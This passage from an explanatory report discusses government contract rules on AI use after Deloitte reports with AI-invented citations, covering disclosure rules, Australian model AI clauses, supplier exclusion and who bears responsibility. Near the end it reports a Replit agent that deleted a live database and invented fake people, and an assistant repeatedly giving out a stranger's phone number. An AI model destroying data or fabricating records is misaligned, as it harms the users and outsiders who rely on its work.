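| Australia, standard contracts | Answer for the work whether or not they used AI | Still in preparation in May 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Declare likely use of AI, if the buyer asks | Optional |
| California | Disclose generative AI that materially affects the work | In the state's manual since February 2025 |
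| United States, federal | Disclose all AI systems used, within 30 days of the award | Draft |

Declaring AI use in advance might not have caught the problem in Deloitte's Australian report. The department had approved Deloitte's use of GPT-4o to analyse code, but the false references came from later work on the citations, which a firm is unlikely to think of when it fills in a form months earlier. Deloitte Canada likewise said it had used AI only for some citations. A contractor could easily consider such a use too minor to declare.

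Knowing that a supplier used AI also doesn't tell the client which references are false. Australia's model AI clauses, which buyers can choose to put in a contract, go further. According to another law firm's guide, Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*, they cover checking AI output for accuracy and require sellers to record which AI systems they used, how they used them and what data went in. Such a record could have shown whether the AI had the text of the Amato orders when the false quotation appeared. A client could get more protection from a simpler rule requiring the supplier to provide a copy of, or a link to, every source it cites, because the supplier couldn't do this for an invented book.

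### Penalties and responsibility

Australia can also exclude a supplier that behaves badly. According to the Australian Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a February hearing, officials have had to consider a supplier's ethical conduct since new rules took effect on 17 November 2025. The department had already suspended one firm, McNair yellowSquares, from its list of management advice suppliers in August 2024. It lifted the suspension about a year later. An outside investigator had blamed the incidents at the firm on an employee who broke company policy.

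Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that Deloitte's position on the list was under review in December 2025 and that officials were asking other departments whether they had concerns about the firm. The February briefing reports no breaches of the government's code of conduct for suppliers, but it covers only consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million. The welfare review cost less than a quarter of that, so a breach there would not have appeared. The briefing also lists at least four larger Deloitte contracts active in the second half of 2025, worth about A$27 million in total, and none had a notification under the code.

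No court ordered Deloitte's repayment or Masad's offer. A Deloitte spokesperson said the firm had resolved the matter directly with its client, Paoli reports. The outcome sets no legal precedent, but it shows one way a client can argue. Rishniw's main point was that the report fell short of professional standards, which would have been equally true if a consultant had made up the references. Australia's planned clause on responsibility would save future clients from arguing about whether AI is an excuse, but Deloitte hadn't used that excuse to keep the money.

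More than one company can share responsibility for an agent. Replit sold the agent that Lemkin used, but the models behind it came from Anthropic. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered the refund himself, so Replit, which had connected the model to a live database, accepted the blame. That seems reasonable for the deletion, which separate databases would have prevented. Responsibility for the fake people is less clear, since the model invented the names but Replit gave it somewhere to put them.

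A contract clause also doesn't protect outsiders. If a shop's customer pays a stranger because an agent made up a username, the customer can at least complain to the shop. The owner of a phone number that an AI assistant keeps giving out isn't a customer of the company that runs the assistant, so the rules for government contractors don't help. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans to add controls for autonomous agents to its technical standard for AI, according to the Department of Finance's May briefing, but that standard is for government systems.
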